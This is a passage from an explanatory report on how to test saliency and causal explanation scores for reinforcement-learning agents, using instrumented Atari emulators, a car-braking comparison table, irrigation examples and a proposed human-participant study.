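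Maier and colleagues wrote two new versions of the Atari 2600 console that could help with the environment's side of such a test. Both exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a standard emulator in all 64 supported games. Maier and colleagues were inspired by neuroscientists who had applied their usual methods to a simulated microprocessor and failed to recover how the chip was organized, even with unlimited data. That chip was from the same family as the Atari's.

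The complete workings of the game are therefore available, and researchers can check whether a change in memory or the joystick causes a change on the screen. The versions also supply gradients, but these are approximations because the console works with discrete bits. Changing a value in memory and running the game again would be a safer way to find a true total effect. A trained agent is still as hard to understand as any other, so it also has to be built with known dependencies.

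One way to test explanations is to cut the connections from some inputs to the network before training, so that those inputs have no direct effect whatever the network learns. Another is to use simple rules that behave identically in normal conditions. For example, on a 1,000-metre road, one car brakes when 50 metres are left and another brakes after travelling 950 metres. The table shows how important the distance travelled is near the braking point, using Wang and colleagues' graph, in which the distance travelled determines the distance left.

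| | Car that uses distance left | Car that uses distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency score of distance travelled | Zero | High |
| Causal score of distance travelled | High | High |
| Effect of changing only the odometer reading | None | Can trigger braking |
| Effect of moving the car forward | Can trigger braking | Can trigger braking |

The saliency score correctly predicts the effect of a faulty odometer, and the causal score correctly predicts the effect of moving the car. If a test used only one of these changes, the choice of change would determine which score did better.

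A fair test would include both faulty readings and changes in the world. For a faulty reading, saliency needs only the policy, so a causal model adds nothing. For a change in the world, saliency can be wrong because it leaves out indirect effects, and the causal score can be wrong because its fitted model is imperfect. The test would therefore have to compare the size of their errors to show which method is better.

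In the irrigation problem, a fitted causal model may have to be very accurate to estimate the total effect better than saliency does. On the day from the worked example, humidity has a direct score of 0.603 and a true total score of 0.593. Using saliency to estimate the total effect would give an error of only 0.010, so a causal model would have to be accurate to within 1.7% to do better. The gap is much larger in the one-step example with S1 and S2, where the direct effect was +1 and the total effect was −6.68. There, a causal model could get the total effect wrong by half and still be much closer than saliency.

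The test should therefore cover environments with weak and strong links between features, many runs in each, and several versions of the causal model, including one with a wrong arrow. Comparing the causal and associational scores with the true total effects from the simulator would show how strong the links and how accurate the model must be for the causal score to be worth the extra work.

People could take part in the same test. One group would see saliency scores, another would see causal scores in the same format, and a third would see no scores. All three would predict what the agent does when a sensor fails and when the weather changes. Comparing the groups' accuracy would show whether either kind of score helps, and the experimenters could record participants' preferences separately.
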